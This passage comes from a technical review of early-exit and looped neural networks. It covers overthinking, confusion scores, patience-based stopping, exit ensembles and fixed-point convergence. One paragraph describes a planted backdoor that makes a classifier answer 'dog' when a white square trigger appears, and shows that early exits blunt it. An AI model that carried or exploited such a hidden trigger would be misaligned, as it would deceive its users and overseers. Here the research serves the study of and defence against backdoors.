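| Share of full computation (%) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
| Images first classified correctly here (%) | 24 | 15 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Of all images, first correct here but wrong at the end (%) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | – |

The network classified 71% of images correctly at some point before its final answer. The final answer was also correct for 55% of all images but wrong for the other 16%. Another 4% were classified correctly only at the end, so final accuracy was 59%. Images classified correctly earlier but wrongly at the end made up 39% of all errors, and up to about half in some networks. Stopping at the first correct answer for every image would save 43% of the computation.

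The share of computation wasted was greater on easier tasks. About 95% of images in CIFAR-10, the ten-class benchmark, did not need the full network, compared with 81% in CIFAR-100 and 69% in Tiny ImageNet. Perfect stopping would save 73%, 55% and 40% of the computation, respectively.

These savings are upper limits, because stopping at the first right answer requires already knowing the correct label. Counting an image as solved if any of seven answers is right also gives the network seven chances, so some early right answers are probably lucky guesses among plausible classes. Right answers that the network later changed to wrong ones had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other right answers, so a confidence threshold would miss most of them.

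Later classifiers sometimes overturn a correct early answer for reasons other than chance. Kaya and colleagues found 46 images that only the first exit classified correctly and, for some of these, mapped which parts of the image influenced the answer. The first exit relied on general shape, while the final classifier relied on fine detail. In one photograph of a banana, the exposed top of the fruit led the final classifier to answer "ice cream".

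In another experiment, the reversal had a known cause. The network had a backdoor, a hidden rule planted during training that made it answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. On images with the square, accuracy was 87% at the fourth exit, 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the final output. Stopping once confidence reached 0.8 raised accuracy on these images to 84%, because most of them exited before the late layers could change the answer.

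### The confusion score

To turn such disagreement into a warning of likely errors, Kaya and colleagues measured how far the class probabilities at each internal exit were from the final ones. For *N* internal exits, the confusion score is:

$$D_i = \sum_k \bigl|p_{\text{final},k} - p_{i,k}\bigr|, \qquad \text{confusion} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the summed distances over the training images. A score of 0 means average disagreement, and a score of 1 means disagreement one standard deviation above average.

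The odd-angled horse from the earlier example had final probabilities of 0.03 for dog, 0.94 for horse and 0.03 for deer. At the first exit they were 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20, so their distance from the final probabilities is 0.39 + 0.56 + 0.17 = 1.12. The distances at the second and third exits are 0.98 and 0.32, and the sum is 2.42. If the sums for the training images had a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the confusion score would be 0.35.

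The score also rises when only confidence changes. Suppose the first three exits all give "horse" 0.40 and the other two classes 0.30 each, and the last exit gives "horse" 0.99 and the others 0.005 each. Each distance is 1.18, the sum is 3.54 and the score is 1.28. This is well above the score for the odd-angled horse, even though every exit's answer is "horse".

For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the average confusion score was −0.29 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones, a gap of one standard deviation. Final confidence averaged 0.93 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones, a gap of less than one standard deviation.

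Kaya and colleagues also used the average scores of right answers as cut-offs. Only 5.5% of errors (228 of 4,135) had lower confusion than the average right answer, while 24% (980) had higher confidence. This favours confusion, but the two cut-offs may flag different shares of the right answers, so AUROC would be a fairer comparison. The figures also come from a single network on a single benchmark.

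### The depth at which an answer becomes fixed

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, studied when a network's answer stops changing, without training any exits. At selected layers, they compared the network's internal state for an image with its states for the training images and took the most common label among the 30 nearest. An image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. Prediction depth corresponds to the last column of the table of horse photographs.

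Baldock and colleagues found that networks were more accurate on images with a low prediction depth. They trained 250 copies of an 18-layer network on each of four image benchmarks, each time leaving out a random tenth of the training images and testing the network on those. In a separate test, an image's depth in one network predicted how much 24 other networks agreed about it. Networks nearly always agreed on images with a low depth, while their answers to images with a high depth varied with the training sample and the random starting weights.

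Such agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Some images had a low prediction depth but a wrong answer. Baldock and colleagues describe these images as looking like a different class. For example, birds in flight against a blue background look like aeroplanes. As with photograph D, the answer for these images is fixed early and is nearly always wrong.

Prediction depth also correlates with confidence. In a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10, an image's average prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the gap between its two highest class scores. Answers that become fixed early therefore tend to have high confidence, and it is unclear how much depth adds to an error predictor that already uses confidence.

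Some late reversals turned correct answers into wrong ones. Baldock and colleagues selected 100 images whose prediction depth was high when the network had not trained on them but low when it had. The full network classified 25% of them correctly, while a nearest-neighbour classifier at the fourth layer got 98% right. But selecting images this way requires training on them with their labels, so it cannot identify new images that should stop at the fourth layer.

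### Stopping after several identical answers

Confusion and prediction depth both require the final answer, so neither can save computation. In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed a stopping rule that uses only the answers so far. A counter rises by one when an exit repeats the previous answer and returns to zero when the answer changes. The network stops when the counter reaches a chosen number, called the patience. If the counter never gets there, the network uses its final answer.

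With a patience of 2, which requires three identical answers in a row, photographs A, C and D stop at exit 3, B stops at exit 5 and E goes to the end. The rule gives the right answer for C because it stops before the reversal, but it cannot help with D.

Zhou and colleagues tested the rule on ALBERT, a 12-layer language model, with an exit after every layer. On MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a patience of 6 raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.1%. Averaged over eight language tasks, the model ran 1.57 times as fast. Stopping by confidence gave 81.5% on MNLI and an average speed-up of 1.95 times. These results differ in speed as well as accuracy, but patience was also more accurate at equal speed on the two tasks for which they plotted both.

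On BERT, a model similar to ALBERT, the rule lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 83.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that BERT's intermediate layers are poorly suited to exits because they never fed an output layer during the original training. ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, including the one that feeds its output layer, which may be why its intermediate states were easier to read.

The patience rule also made the model harder to fool. Under an attack that made small changes to the text, accuracy on MNLI was 9.8% for ordinary ALBERT, 15.4% with confidence exits and 30.2% with patience. With patience, the attacker has to mislead several classifiers in a row.

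Accuracy first rises with patience and then falls. A few exits may agree by accident if patience is too low. When it is too high, late reversals reset the counter, so more inputs reach the final classifier, which is subject to overthinking. ALBERT did best with a patience of 6 or 7.

Zhou and colleagues also derived a condition under which patience improves accuracy on two-class tasks. Suppose *n* internal exits each have error rate *q*, the final classifier has error rate *p*, and the patience is *t*. The rule helps if:

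$$n - t < \left(\frac{1}{2q}\right)^{t}\frac{p}{q} - p$$

For *n* = 12, *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.1, a patience of 3 fails the condition, since 9 is more than 7.7. A patience of 4 satisfies it, since 8 is less than 19.4.

The proof multiplies the error rates of successive exits, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Five exits that each err on 20% of inputs would all be wrong on about 0.03% of inputs (0.2<sup>5</sup>) if their errors were independent, but on 20% if they always erred on the same inputs. The accompanying simulation also makes the exits err independently, and its best patience was about 3, half of what real models needed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated exits all being equally accurate. Shared errors in real models could also explain it, because each repeated answer would then add less evidence.

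### Average accuracy can hide individual losses

A network's accuracy can rise from one exit to the next even as many individual answers change from right to wrong. Suppose the first exit classifies 60 of 100 images correctly, and the second misclassifies 10 of those but corrects 20 of the first exit's errors. Accuracy rises to 70%, although the second exit has reversed one in six of the first exit's correct answers.

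*Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Allingham and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that accuracy figures often don't separate. Marginal monotonicity means that average quality never falls as the network computes more, while conditional monotonicity means that quality never falls for any single input. The difference matters when a device may have to stop at any moment, because with only marginal monotonicity, a faster device could give a worse answer to the same image than a slower one.

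They measured the largest fall in the probability of the correct class *y* from any exit to a later one:

$$\max_{m' > m}\ \max\bigl(p_m(y) - p_{m'}(y),\, 0\bigr)$$

In a Multi-Scale DenseNet on CIFAR-100, average accuracy rose with each exit. Yet for about 25% of test images, the probability of the correct class fell by at least 0.5 at some point. For one image, that probability was about 0.75 at the second exit, near zero at the fourth, about 0.8 at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the last.

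About 30% of test images went from a right answer to a wrong one at some later exit. Kaya and colleagues found that destructive overthinking affected 13% of images on the same benchmark, but they counted only images whose final answer was wrong. The 30% figure includes images that the network later got right again. The networks also differed.

Jazbec and colleagues tried two corrections that do not require retraining. One is to return the most confident answer so far instead of the latest. This prevents an uncertain later answer from replacing a confident earlier one, but it can also preserve a confident mistake.

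The other correction multiplies the class scores from all exits so far:

$$p_m(k) = \frac{1}{Z_m}\prod_{i=1}^{m}\max\bigl(z_{i,k},\,0\bigr)^{i/M}$$

Here *z*<sub>i,k</sub> is the score of class *k* at exit *i* before the softmax, *M* is the number of exits, and *Z*<sub>m</sub> makes the results add up to one. The exponent gives later exits more weight. If a class has a negative score at any exit, its product is zero at that exit and all later ones.

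Suppose the first exit of a two-exit network gives dog, horse and deer scores of 4, 1 and −1. With an exponent of one half at this exit, the terms are 2, 1 and 0, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If the second exit gives scores of 1, 4 and 5, multiplying them by the first exit's terms gives 2, 4 and 0, and "horse" has a probability of 0.67. "Deer" has the highest score at the second exit, but its probability remains 0 because its term at the first exit was 0. If every product is 0, the network uses the ordinary probabilities at the current exit.

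On CIFAR-100, the product reduced the share of images whose answer changed from right to wrong from about 30% to about 13%, and average accuracy improved. On ImageNet, the probability of the correct class never fell by more than 0.01 for any test image. Averaging or multiplying the ordinary probabilities helped less.

A network isn't necessarily useful just because its probability for the correct class never falls from one exit to the next. Jazbec and colleagues point out that a network that always gave the correct class a probability of zero would meet this condition. Their product also starts with low probabilities because many classes remain after the first exits, which makes those exits underconfident and increases their calibration error. The method works less well with few classes, and they recommend keeping the most confident answer when there are fewer than five.

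### Cascaded networks

The trajectories described so far come from separate classifiers along a stack of layers. In *Improving Anytime Prediction with Parallel Cascaded Networks and a Temporal-Difference Loss*, Iuzzolino, Mozer and Bengio (2021) instead obtained a trajectory by reading one classifier repeatedly while the layers below it were still updating.

The cascaded network is a modified residual network. In a residual network, each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its input, which a direct connection carries past the block. In the cascaded version, the correction arrives one step late, while information on the direct connection arrives at once. All the blocks update at every step, at first with incomplete input from the blocks below. With eight blocks, the output stops changing after nine updates and equals that of an ordinary network with the same weights.

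Iuzzolino and colleagues also changed the training target. Usually each step is trained to predict the correct label. In most of their experiments, only the last step was trained to predict the label, and each earlier step was trained to predict the network's own output at the next step. This avoids penalising the first steps for missing labels they cannot yet predict, and it gave higher final accuracy on all three benchmarks in their main comparison.

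A cascaded network tends to commit to an answer sooner when the image is more typical. Iuzzolino and colleagues timed commitment as the first step after which the confidence of one class stayed above 0.83. They measured typicality as the chance that a network classifies the image correctly without having trained on it. The rank correlation between speed and typicality was 0.49 with the new training target and 0.33 with ordinary training. Speed was less closely related to how consistently people labelled the image, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.15.

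They then trained a second, small network to detect images from unfamiliar collections using the first network's output over time. It did better with the outputs from all steps than with the final output alone, whether it received confidence, entropy, class probabilities or raw scores, so the changing output contains information that the final output lacks. But the second network learned from examples of unfamiliar images, and its task was to recognise them, not to predict errors on familiar ones.

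### Exits as an ensemble

An ensemble combines the answers of several classifiers, usually by averaging their probabilities. The standard version trains several networks separately, so it multiplies the computation. An early-exit network already contains several classifiers. *Robust and Efficient Uncertainty Aware Biosignal Classification via Early Exit Ensembles*, by Campbell, Qendro and colleagues, describes them as sub-networks that share weights.

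Qendro, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Early Exit Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested ensembles made from a network's own exits, using three kinds of network and three sets of medical images. These gave better-calibrated uncertainty than an ensemble of separate networks, and accuracy was up to 2% higher than for a single network. For language models, *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes a related method that combines all the exits reached so far. The method performed better than earlier stopping methods, but the extra classifiers it needed to imitate the skipped layers added computation.

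Agreement between exits is weaker evidence than agreement between independent classifiers because the exits share layers. Suppose five exits each answer a two-class question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would be right on 32.8% of inputs and all five would be wrong on 0.03%, so a unanimous answer would be right 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose that 10% of inputs contain a misleading feature that makes all five exits wrong, and that on the rest each exit errs independently 11.1% of the time. Each exit is still right on 80% of inputs overall. All five are right on 49.9% of inputs and all five are wrong on 10.0%, so a unanimous answer is right only 83.3% of the time. The exits agree unanimously more often than before, but their unanimous answer is only slightly more reliable than a single exit's answer.

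Repeated answers from a language model are an extreme case, because they all come from the same weights. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement among such answers with the correctness of the majority answer. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but never above 0.6. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement fails as a signal when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, and that other models tended to disagree with it in those cases.

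Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), in *QUTE*, compared exits with separate networks directly, using very small models meant for cheap devices. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, and calibration on clean inputs alone:

| Task | Measure | One network | Ensemble of exits | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
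| | ECE | 0.014 | 0.108 | 0.034 |
| Spoken words | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| | ECE | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| | ECE | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.015 |

Combining exits clearly improved discrimination on one task and hardly changed it on the other two. Ensembles of separate networks did little better, so sharing layers did not hurt discrimination much here. However, each of those ensembles had only two members, while the exit ensemble averaged three classifiers, and the networks had only a few layers to share.

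Early exits also have to be accurate enough to be useful in an ensemble. Without extra layers, two early exits reached 60% and 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84% for the final classifier, and made a poor ensemble. Adding layers to the exits makes them accurate enough, but it also makes them behave more like the final classifier. Ghanathe and Wilton found that, in a larger network, an ensemble of exits with added layers became overconfident on severely corrupted images.

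Differences in depth can still be useful. When Ghanathe and Wilton added fog to images, average confidence fell by 30% in their shallowest network and 11% in their deepest. When they added random noise, it fell by 7% in the shallowest and 13% in the deepest. These networks were trained separately, but exits at different depths in one network might differ in the same way. Disagreement between exits could then reveal a corruption that one of them misses.

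*SQUAD* (Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues, 2026) avoids shared weights by running three early-exit networks side by side. They stop at a given depth only if at least two agree and their confidence passes a statistical test. For example, if two networks agree with confidences of 0.98 and 0.96, the average is 0.97, but with only two votes the test's lower bound is 0.907. With a threshold of 0.95, the networks would continue to the next exit.

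Gambella and colleagues chose networks that tended to disagree, because a vote among networks with the same biases would only reinforce a wrong answer. They expected this problem to be worst at the earliest exits. On CIFAR-100, pairs of their networks gave different answers for 21.3% of images at the first exit and 17.5% at the last. The combined system reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for a single early-exit network with about the same delay, but used 2.8 times as much computation in total. Its expected calibration error was also lower, at 0.083 compared with 0.092. The single network had a different design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separate weights.

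Networks with separate weights can also make the same mistakes, because they learn from similar data. Most of the separately trained networks made the same mistakes on the images that Baldock and colleagues describe as looking like a different class.

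## Whether a recurrent network's state has settled

A looped network can give the same answer for several iterations while its state is still changing, and a later iteration may then change the answer. The state can show whether this is still possible. The network applies the same block at every iteration, so if one iteration leaves the state unchanged, every later one will too, and the answer is final. However, a final answer can still be wrong, and a state that has almost stopped changing can start to change more again.

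### Measuring change between iterations

Researchers mostly use three measures. With *s*<sub>t</sub> for the state after iteration *t* and *p*<sub>t</sub> for the class probabilities read from it, these are distance, cosine similarity and KL divergence:

$$d_t = \lVert s_t - s_{t-1}\rVert, \qquad \cos_t = \frac{s_t\cdot s_{t-1}}{\lVert s_t\rVert\,\lVert s_{t-1}\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_t = \sum_k p_t(k)\,\ln\frac{p_t(k)}{p_{t-1}(k)}$$

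The distance between successive states is zero at a fixed point. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two states. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways. KL divergence compares successive predictions and is zero when they are identical. Computing it requires running the output layer after every iteration, which is slow in a language model that has to score tens of thousands of tokens.

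Dividing the distance by the state's length often helps, because a distance of 0.5 is large for a state of length 1 but negligible for one of length 1,000. In the second part of *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, published in September 2026, Huang and colleagues count a token as settled once this relative change falls below 2% and stays there for all later iterations they observed. This excludes states that pause and then change again. But a network cannot use this definition to decide when to stop, because it depends on iterations that have not happened yet.

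A state that never settles can still look settled. Suppose each iteration adds 1 to a state that started at 1. The distance between successive states is always 1, but their cosine similarity is always 1 too, as it would be if the state had stopped changing, and the relative change falls to 1% by the time the state reaches 100. Blayney and colleagues saw this in untrained networks that used one common arrangement of layers and did not re-inject the input. The state grew without limit, each iteration's contribution became negligible by comparison, and cosine similarity made the state look settled.

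The KL divergence between successive predictions can be small even when the answer changes. For the odd-angled horse, the divergences were 0.012, 0.231 and 0.098. The answer changed from "dog" to "horse" at the step with the smallest divergence. The two classes were nearly tied, so a slight shift was enough to reverse their order.

A distance threshold can also stop the loop while the state is still moving in a spiral, if its steps level off at a small length. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, looped parts of a small language model and found that the state's steps shrank within five to ten iterations but kept changing direction. They instead stopped the loop when the difference between consecutive steps fell below a threshold twice in a row. Loosening this threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about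 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss of quality. The distance rule lost quality sharply at its loosest setting, and a rule based on KL divergence preserved quality but was slower.

Requiring two low readings may explain part of that advantage. The cosine between successive steps levelled off at roughly 0.5 to 0.65. If the steps are equally long, the difference between them is then 84% to 100% of their length, so the new measure and the step length would cross a threshold at nearly the same time. The new measure is also zero when a state drifts steadily in a straight line.

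### Two rules that settle

Repeatedly applying the rule "add one and halve", or *x* → (*x* + 1)/2, approaches 1 from any starting number. From either 9 or −7, the first four steps change the number by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and after each step the remaining distance to 1 equals the size of that change.

In general, suppose each iteration multiplies the distance between any two states by at most κ, a number below 1. Then there is exactly one fixed point, *s*\*, and the last change limits how far away it can be:

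$$\lVert s_t - s^{*}\rVert \le \frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,\lVert s_t - s_{t-1}\rVert$$

For the halving rule, κ is 0.5, so the remaining distance is at most the last change. If κ is 0.99, the remaining distance can be up to 99 times the last change. A small change therefore shows that the state is close to its end point only if the changes are shrinking quickly.

The rule *z* → tanh(2*z*) behaves differently. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Here are its values from two starting points:

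| Iteration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, starting at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| State, starting at −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.64 | −0.85 | −0.94 | −0.95 | −0.96 |
| Size of change | – | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

Suppose a positive state means "yes", a negative one means "no", and the right answer is "yes". Both runs settle through changes of exactly the same size and differ only in where they started, so no measure of settling can distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

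Zero is also a fixed point of this rule, but an unstable one. Starting from 0.001, the first iteration changes the state by only 0.001, and each of the next few roughly doubles the state. A network that stops when the change is below 0.01 would stop after the first iteration, before the state had moved noticeably towards either answer.

### Path independence

A network is path independent on an input if it ends up in the same place, or the same repeating pattern, whatever state it starts from. The halving rule is path independent and the tanh rule is not. To measure this property, Anil and colleagues devised the asymptotic alignment score:

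1. Run the network on each input in a batch from its usual starting state, and record where each run ends.
2. Run every input again, starting from the end state of a different input.
3. Take the cosine similarity between the two end states of each input, and average over the batch.

A score of 1 means that starting from another input's end state made no difference to the direction of the result.

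Adding an input *e* to the tanh rule, so that *z* → tanh(2*z* + *e*), shows how the score works. With inputs of 0.2 and −0.2 and a starting state of 0, the runs end at 0.97 and −0.97. If each run instead starts from the other's end state, the first ends at −0.93 and the second at 0.93. The cosine between each input's two end states is −1, so the score is −1. With inputs of 1 and −1, each run reaches its original end state even after the swap, so the score is 1. The end state here depends on the starting state only when the input is weak, which suggests why path independence might indicate how reliable an answer is.

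Anil and colleagues trained networks to find routes through mazes of 9 by 9 cells and to track whether the number of ones so far in a 32-bit string was odd or even. They then tested them on larger problems. They also searched for hostile starting states that would lead each network as far as possible from its usual end state:

| Test | Network | Alignment score | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy from a hostile start (%) |
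|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 mazes | Path dependent | 0.32 | 87.12 | 0 |
| | Path independent | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 64-bit strings | Path dependent | 0.62 | 66.66 | 0 |
| | Path independent | 0.99 | 100 | 100 |

To test whether path independence causes the better accuracy, the researchers retrained twelve of the bit-string networks. Starting the network's state from random noise on half the training examples raised both the alignment score and accuracy, as did randomly varying the number of iterations. Penalizing the network for reaching similar end states lowered both. The penalty is the more direct test because it acts on path independence itself, whereas the random starts and iteration counts could also have improved accuracy in other ways.

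The relationship also held for individual inputs. In the bit-string networks trained partly from random noise, answers were much more likely to be right for inputs with high alignment. Among networks that did well on familiar inputs, path independence on unfamiliar ones correlated strongly with accuracy. Measuring path independence can therefore help find errors without labels, although it takes at least one extra run per input and can miss errors, because a network may reach the same wrong state from every start.

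Path independence does not require the state to settle, and an unsettled state is not necessarily a sign of error. One maze network's state ended in a repeating cycle, but the network still had an alignment score of 0.99 and found 99.98% of routes. In another, consecutive states were an average of 11.83 apart on mazes of the training size, compared with 1.4 in a similar network, but the two networks' accuracies were 99.96% and 99.99% respectively.

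### False fixed points in a puzzle solver

The tanh rule has a counterpart in a trained network. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a looped network for puzzles, mainly on extremely hard Sudokus. HRM starts every puzzle from the same state, and its output layer can produce a completed grid from the state after each iteration. After training on variants of 1,000 puzzles, it solved 55.0% of the test set.

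Averaged over all puzzles, its error fell smoothly from one iteration to the next. On a single puzzle, the error usually fell quickly at first and then stayed level for many iterations, until it either dropped suddenly to zero or the iterations ran out. Ren and Liu distinguish four kinds of trajectory:

| Trajectory | What the state does | Final grid |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches a fixed point within a few iterations | Right |
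| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point, then jumps to another | Right |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Reaches a fixed point | Wrong |

A settling measure can flag trivial failures, but it counts non-trivial failures as finished. In a non-trivial success, the state changes little for a while before HRM corrects the grid, so a rule that stops at the first small change would return a wrong grid.

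The points where the state lingers are false fixed points. Ren and Liu mapped the states around one such point and around the true solution to the same puzzle. Both points attracted nearby states, with a clear boundary between them. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two iterations when it started on the solution's side of the boundary, but got stuck for many iterations or permanently when it started on the other side.

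They also counted the conflicts in each grid, meaning surplus digits in its rows, columns and boxes. A row with two fives and no seven, for example, adds one conflict. The count had a shallow local minimum at the false fixed point, rising slightly and then falling to zero on the way to the solution. They say it is too early to conclude that HRM minimises this count. In Sudoku, the count can expose some false fixed points, since a settled grid with conflicts must be wrong, but few tasks have rules that allow such a check.

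HRM also failed on very easy puzzles. Ren and Liu took completed Sudokus and blanked out a single row or cell. HRM often found the solution in its first iterations and then changed it to a wrong grid, and it stayed stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. Sometimes it never reached the right grid, even with one cell missing, because nothing in its design forces it to keep the digits it is given. But on the hard test puzzles, it kept every right answer it reached.

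Ren and Liu attribute this to HRM's training, which used only very hard puzzles and adjusted each iteration separately, so the model had little exposure to nearly finished grids. When they added a copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on hard ones rose to 59.9%.

Most of the remaining improvement came from repeated, varied attempts. In one version, HRM solved nine copies of each puzzle with the digits renamed, for example with every 1 written as a 7. In another, ten versions of the network saved during training each made an attempt. A vote among the attempts that stopped within the iteration limit decided the final grid. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

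| Attempts | Original training | With easier copies added |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten saved networks | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Renamed digits | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Saved networks and renamed digits | 85.4 | 96.9 |

The vote resembles a test of path independence, since renaming the digits sends the state along a different route to what should be the same solution. Each of these Sudokus has only one solution, so successful attempts always agree, while failed ones can differ. The drawback is that either kind of variation alone takes roughly ten times as much computation.

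Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons. The sudden drops in error support this better than the gains from voting, because voting also improves many other kinds of network. Ren and Liu also found false fixed points in mazes, but less often.

### When each token settles

A language model has a separate state for each token, and these states may not settle at the same time. Huang and colleagues found that tokens in a Huginn-style model settled after different numbers of iterations, and that later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. The correlation between a token's position and its settling time was only 0.14.

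Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured this in more detail. Logan trained a model of the same design with 57 million parameters, varying the number of iterations at random around a mean of eight. In the table, a token is still changing if the KL divergence from its previous prediction is above 0.001:

| Iteration | Mean KL divergence | Mean distance | Tokens still changing (%) |
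|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 24.7 | 99.8 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 7.85 | 96.3 |
| 6 | 0.0037 | 2.60 | 72.7 |
| 7 | 0.0014 | 1.52 | 33.0 |
| 8 | 0.00054 | 0.90 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 0.0000085 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The seventh iteration noticeably affected only a third of the tokens, so the median token had settled by the sixth. Spaces needed the fewest iterations on average and words the most.

Logan then froze each token's prediction once its KL divergence fell below a threshold. Logan reports that this matched the quality of running eight iterations for every token while averaging only 4.94, or 38% fewer. The losses listed in the same study are slightly less favourable. Eight iterations for every token gave a loss of 3.189, while the stopping rule gave 3.192 at an average of five iterations and reached 3.189 only at an average of seven. Running five iterations for every token gave 3.199, so much of the saving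 is available without measuring KL divergence. The rule had a clearer advantage at an average of three iterations, with a loss of 3.231 compared with 3.272 for running three iterations for every token.

As an alternative, Logan trained a linear readout to predict from a single state whether the model's most probable token would change later. The readout needed an average of 7.99 iterations to match the output quality of eight, so it saved almost no computation. The comparison somewhat favours the KL rule, because that rule uses two successive predictions and responds to changes in any token's probability. The readout used only one state, and its training labels recorded only whether the top token changed.

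The 38% refers to iterations, not time. The test program ran every token through all the iterations and discarded the surplus. Logan estimates that a better implementation could be about 1.5 times as fast. Evidence from one small model and one training run shows that stopping when predictions settle loses little, but Logan did not test whether settled predictions were more often right.

### When the size of the change reveals little

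In another language model, whether the state had settled did not indicate how much computation a question needed. Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, modified a 27-billion-parameter model so that each layer mixes a little of its output for the previous token into its computation for the current one. The model can also run all its layers several times before producing a token.

Aviss measured the distance between successive states at 1,536 token positions and grouped the positions by whether the network needed one, two or four iterations to answer the question correctly. By the second iteration, the distance had fallen to the same near-zero level in all three groups. The distance also did not predict whether the next iteration would help or harm.

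Those further iterations lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, from 55.1% with one iteration per token to 47.0% with two, 47.5% with three and 42.9% with four. Of the 109 questions that the model answered correctly with one iteration, it got 36 wrong with four, while it got only 12 of the other 89 right. Continued change did not always lead to wrong answers, however. The model answered 53 questions correctly at all four settings, although it wrote a different text each time.

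Differences in training are one likely reason Aviss's results contrast with Logan's. Logan's model ran up to 32 iterations in training and had to predict well from many depths. Aviss's model never iterated on a token during training, so it wasn't trained to improve its state or keep it stable over repeated passes.

Logan compared predictions, while Aviss measured the distance between states and argues that this distance missed important changes. At some positions, the most probable token changed between iterations even though most of the state looked stable. Where the state also reorganised sharply, a median of 54 of the 100 most probable tokens dropped out of the top 100. KL divergence would register such changes, but measuring it would take extra computation because Aviss's model runs its output layer only after the last iteration. In Logan's model, the two measures fell together, which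 suggests that the choice between them matters most when training has not prepared a network to iterate.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Logan measured the average quality of single-token predictions, which can level off as soon as those predictions stop changing. Aviss checked whether a long written solution ended in the right answer. That answer depends on hundreds of tokens, and changing one can change all the text that follows.

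### Cycles and drift

A recurrent network's state can look settled when measured once per iteration but keep changing when measured after every layer. Blayney and colleagues showed that when a block of several layers reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it reaches a fixed point of its own. In a four-layer block, the state then cycles through the same four values in every iteration. They found this pattern in Huginn, in a looped model called Parcae and in a version of the language model Llama converted to looping.

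A true cycle shows up even when the measurements are one full iteration apart. The rule *z* → −tanh(2*z*) ends up alternating between 0.96 and −0.96, so the distance between successive states stays at 1.92. The distance between states two iterations apart is zero, which reveals the cycle. If the answer depends on the sign of the state, it changes at every iteration, but if it depends only on the size, it stays constant even though the state never settles. The maze network that cycled and still found nearly every route was probably closer to the second case.

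Geiping and colleagues reported true cycles in Huginn, but these cycles appear to be rare. On a set of school mathematics problems, Blayney and colleagues found that about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point, rising to 0.14% when a long description of the model's character preceded the problem. They found almost no such tokens in the converted Llama model. These figures depend on thresholds they chose by inspecting the trajectories.

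Ouro's state drifts instead of cycling. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that Ouro turns its state into a readable prediction at the end of each iteration and rebuilds its internal content in the next, whereas Huginn carries content forward. This may help explain the difference. Ouro's training rewards these predictions but does not require the state to stay still beyond the fourth iteration.

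Whether the state settles also depends on the design of the loop. Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae-style models in which they could set the factor that multiplies the old state at each iteration, separately from the layers' contributions. The halving rule uses a factor of 0.5, so the influence of the starting state fades, but it may not fade with a factor of 1. The models trained on at most 16 iterations. Beyond that, the state of the model with a factor of 1 kept growing and its predictions got worse, while a model with a factor of 0.25 remained steady.

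### How training affects settling

A network that always runs the same number of iterations in training can come to depend on that number. Logan trained two smaller models on children's stories, one with exactly four iterations and one with a number that varied around four. The first had a loss of 1.97 after four iterations but 2.50 after 16. The second had a loss of 1.89 after four and 1.88 after 16. Varying the number, as Huginn's training also did, makes the network keep its states usable after many different numbers of iterations.

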